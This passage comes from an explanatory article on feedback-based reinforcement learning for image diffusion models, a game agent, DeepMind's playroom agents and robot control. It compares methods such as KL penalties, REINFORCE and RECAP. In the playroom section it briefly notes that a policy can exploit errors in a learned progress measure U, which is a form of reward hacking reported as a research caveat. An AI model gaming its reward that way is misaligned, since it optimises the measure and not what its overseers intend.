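| Right number, colour and position of objects | 63% | 95% | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Correctly written text in the picture | 59% | 92% | 4.06 | 3.66 |
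| PickScore, learned from human comparisons | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

Only the last reward represents a goal that is hard to define precisely. The object reward is calculated with a formula. For example, a picture with three giraffes instead of the requested four scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for counting. Without the KL penalty, models trained on PickScore kept their image quality but lost variety, producing nearly identical pictures in a single style from different starting noise.

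Liu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early, although Gao's team had found that it was for language models. The two results may not conflict, because Gao's team measured the quality that the reward was meant to predict, while Liu's team mostly measured things the reward left out, such as whether a picture with the right number of giraffes still looked good. A penalty can protect those other qualities without making the reward more accurate. The penalty served the same purpose in GPT-2's style tasks.

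Later work has mostly kept this framework and tried to fix its weak points. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that GRPO gives every denoising step the same advantage. If early steps determine the number of giraffes in a picture and the last steps only sharpen their fur, GRPO penalizes both equally for a wrong number. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses samples from older versions of the policy, for video as well as images, and uses probability ratios to correct for how the policy has changed since. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats denoising as a series of decisions and trains without a value function.

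*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reinforcement learning on diffusion models fits verifiable rewards more naturally than human feedback, because it consists of a chain of steps with one reward at the end. But rewards learned from human preferences, such as PickScore, also come at the end, and no automatic check can establish whether a picture is beautiful.

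The idea has also spread from pictures to robots, since some robot controllers generate movements by denoising. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) puts one decision process inside another. The outer steps are the robot's movements, and the inner steps are the denoising steps that produce each movement. PPO trains both, and fine-tuning only the last few denoising steps is often enough. According to *Score-Based Diffusion Policy Compatible with Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Transport* (2025), treating denoising as a decision process is often unstable, and the two-layer version reduces the instability but only works with a particular architecture.

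### A game agent trained like a chatbot

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) took the chatbot training recipe back to games, using Bleeding Edge, a team fighting game for the Xbox. Players start on a small island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose one particular jumppad and, like a human player, saw only the screen.

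The training followed the stages used for language models:

1. A network with 103 million parameters learned to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play.
2. It then imitated 300 successful runs, 100 to each jumppad.
3. The agent played by itself, and a program compared its attempts. It preferred the chosen jumppad to the others and any jumppad to none. Where two attempts ended equally well, it preferred the faster one.
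4. A reward model learned from these comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. The agent trained on that reward with REINFORCE for about a day of play.

| Agent | Reached any jumppad |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% |
| Imitation of general play | 56% |
| Imitation of the 300 runs only, without general play first | About 80% |
| Imitation of general play, then the 300 runs | 89% |
| After all stages | Nearly 100%, at the chosen jumppad |

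General pretraining also taught agents to recover from mistakes. Pretrained agents that missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind it sometimes turned round and tried again, although none of the 300 runs showed this recovery. Agents trained only on those runs kept running into the wall. DAgger was designed to fix this same drift, but here varied pretraining data provided some of the missing examples.

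The team built the reward model on top of the fine-tuned agent so that it could use what the agent had learned about the game. Trained on around 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted over 90% of preferences correctly. The program compared every attempt in a set with every other, so 15 attempts give 105 comparisons. The team estimates that a person could do this labelling in less than an hour. A reward model that used random projections of the screen was less accurate at every dataset size. For the right-hand jumppad, its accuracy fell to about 20% as comparisons were added, possibly because it had learned to score attempts from one starting point higher.

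Ibarz's team found no significant benefit from pretraining part of their Atari reward model, so this looks like a finding from language models that holds in a game when the pretrained agent is better. However, a random projection is a weak baseline because it isn't trained and it received only single frames, while the agent's network took in about three seconds of play. A fairer comparison would train a network of the same size from scratch on the preferences.

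Jelley and colleagues chose REINFORCE partly because of Ahmadian's results with language models. Their agent learned without clipping, a value function or a KL penalty. They think the penalty was unnecessary because they trained only the last part of the network, which limited how far the agent could change. Their success suggests that a competent starting policy can make PPO's extra parts unnecessary in a game too, at least on a ten-second task. However, they didn't run PPO for comparison.

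The recipe taught agents to go left reliably, but after a day of training, those meant to go right reached the correct jumppad only about 40% of the time. Imitating the 300 runs had narrowed the agent's behaviour so much that only 1% of its successful runs to the right began from the two right-hand starting points. From those points, it almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded, so there was little to reinforce. The team fixed this by adding a stage in which the agent imitated the 20% of its own attempts that the reward model scored highest. Language-model researchers had used a similar method.

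This experiment doesn't show that the recipe can teach a game agent a loosely defined goal, because a program can check which jumppad the agent reached. A program also gave all the preferences, without error. In the 2022 Minecraft contest, KAIROS used a similar recipe with human judges and longer tasks, and scored no better than imitation.

### Marking progress in a playroom

Two years earlier, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind had trained agents on human judgments in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They used a simulated house full of toys and furniture, where one player gives instructions or asks questions and the other responds. According to DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), which introduced an earlier version of this world, a virtual setting avoids the technical difficulties of robot hardware.

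The agent started out by imitating people. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes this stage and gives a practical reason for it: people are more willing to keep playing with an agent that already shows some intelligence.

Side-by-side comparisons worked badly in the playroom. Two five-minute episodes can have different rooms, instructions and conversations, so a preference for one reveals little about the agent. Even episodes that start the same soon diverge. The team instead asked people to watch one episode and mark the moments when the agent made progress or made a mistake. Raters made about 14 marks per episode and over 5 million in total.

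The reward model turns these marks into comparisons between moments of the same episode. If someone marks progress between time 1 and time 2, the model should give time 2 a higher value, U. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward for each step is

r = U(after) − U(before)

Suppose U starts at 0.2, rises to 0.9 when the agent picks up the cup it was asked for, and falls to 0.5 when the agent drops the cup. The rewards are the changes in U, +0.7 and −0.4, which add up to the overall change of 0.3. This has the same form as a safe shaping reward, except that the team learned the measure of progress from people instead of writing it by hand. It isn't completely safe, because U depends on everything the agent has seen, not just on where it is, and a policy can still exploit errors in U.

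The agent trained with both imitation and this reward succeeded in 89% of live interactions with people, which was 92% or 93% of the human success rate (the paper gives both figures). It also did better than an imitation agent more than twice its size. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, its success rate was roughly double that of imitation alone.

The team also trained agents on the rewards from the scripted tests. These agents did well on the tests but badly on instructions from real people, which is direct evidence that a learned reward can capture something a hand-written one misses. But human feedback helped less with answering questions than with movement. It could also train the agent to be short-sighted, because people may mark a necessary detour as a mistake.

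These results also support those who argue that the Minecraft contests were too small a test. Abramson's team had marks on about 365,000 five-minute episodes, or roughly 30,000 hours of play, while contestants had ten hours of feedback. With the larger amount, in a 3D world, adding feedback clearly beat imitation alone. However, the playroom tasks were shorter and the feedback took a different form.

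### Robots that learn from success and correction

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" to control a robot's arms. The company Physical Intelligence trained one with a method called RECAP, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π\*0.6*. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

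People give RECAP two kinds of feedback. Raters judge several aspects of each attempt, and the team combines their answers into a label of success or failure. In some attempts, an operator also takes control when the robot is going wrong and shows it how to recover. This is a form of DAgger in which the human decides when to step in.

A value function then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 400 steps at one moment and 300 after the robot has taken another 50. The advantage is 400 − 50 − 300 = 50, since the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 420, the advantage is −70. The team labels actions whose advantage is above a certain threshold "Advantage: positive" and the others "Advantage: negative". It trains the model to imitate all of them with the label as part of the input, then always gives the model the positive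 label when it controls the robot. This way, the model can learn from its failures without treating them as examples to follow.

For the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, adding this practice on the robot more than doubled successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where it often got this wrong. After two rounds of training with 600 attempts each, using only success labels and no corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

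On the T-shirts and shorts task, PPO performed far worse than RECAP with the same data. Some of the data came from older policies, and the team had to restrict PPO's updates severely to keep training stable. PPO also needs probabilities that are hard to calculate with flow matching, and RECAP doesn't. The result shows that an algorithm used for chatbots can work poorly on a robot even when training starts from a large pretrained model. But this was one task and the team's own version of PPO, so it doesn't show that PPO is generally bad for robots.

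RECAP also uses a value function, which many chatbot training recipes no longer do. This is consistent with the argument that value functions are more useful when tasks are long and involve luck, but Amin and colleagues didn't test RECAP without one.

RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, which assumes that the operators are right. Amin and colleagues admit that taking over is disruptive and that even experts are inconsistent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, still kept the rule when it used RECAP as a baseline.

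*RePO-VLA* (2026) collects corrections more aggressively, by deliberately making the robot slip or moving objects out of place and then recording how a person recovers. This provides many examples of serious problems that rarely arise in normal operation. The team compared its method with a reproduction of RECAP's learning step that left out RECAP's repeated practice, and says the results don't show that either method is better.

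Corrections are also useful for computer-use models, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard. For UI-TARS (2025), ByteDance had annotators find mistaken actions in the model's own attempts and supply the right ones, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected action over the mistaken one. Both actions start from the same screen, so the comparison avoids the problem that Abramson's team had with whole episodes.

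### Does this support transfer from games to language models?

Jelley's success fits the argument for transfer, since feedback methods should work in either direction if they depend only on the form of the problem. It fits equally well with the view that pretraining makes the two settings alike, because a chatbot recipe should then also work on a game agent that has already learned to play from people.

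The two views predict different results for agents without pretraining, but there is little evidence to test these predictions. Jelley's team also trained agents only on the 300 runs before putting them through the later stages. The pretrained agent learned to go left better than an agent of the same size without pretraining, but was worse at going right because its behaviour was narrower. Results varied a lot between runs, but general pretraining wasn't essential on this easy task. All these agents had at least learned to imitate successful runs, so the results don't show what would happen to a method developed on random networks, as the 2017 methods were.

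Pretraining also doesn't remove all the other differences. The playroom and robot models both started from imitation, but their teams replaced side-by-side comparisons with marks, success labels and corrections. They probably did this mainly because the tasks were long and nobody could reset the situations. A method tested on a pretrained game agent is more likely to help a chatbot than one tested on a randomly initialized network, but task length and the form of feedback still matter.

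Researchers often don't report failures, so published results also make the method look easier to transfer than it is. KAIROS's poor result is public because the Minecraft contest ranked every entry.

Jelley's trouble with the right-hand jumppad may be the most useful result from games for understanding language models. Supervised fine-tuning can remove behaviour that people would have preferred, leaving no examples of it for reinforcement learning to reward. The same could happen to a chatbot that learned to imitate a narrow set of answers. A map of the agent's routes revealed the cause in the game, but somebody would have to notice which kinds of answer had disappeared from a chatbot.
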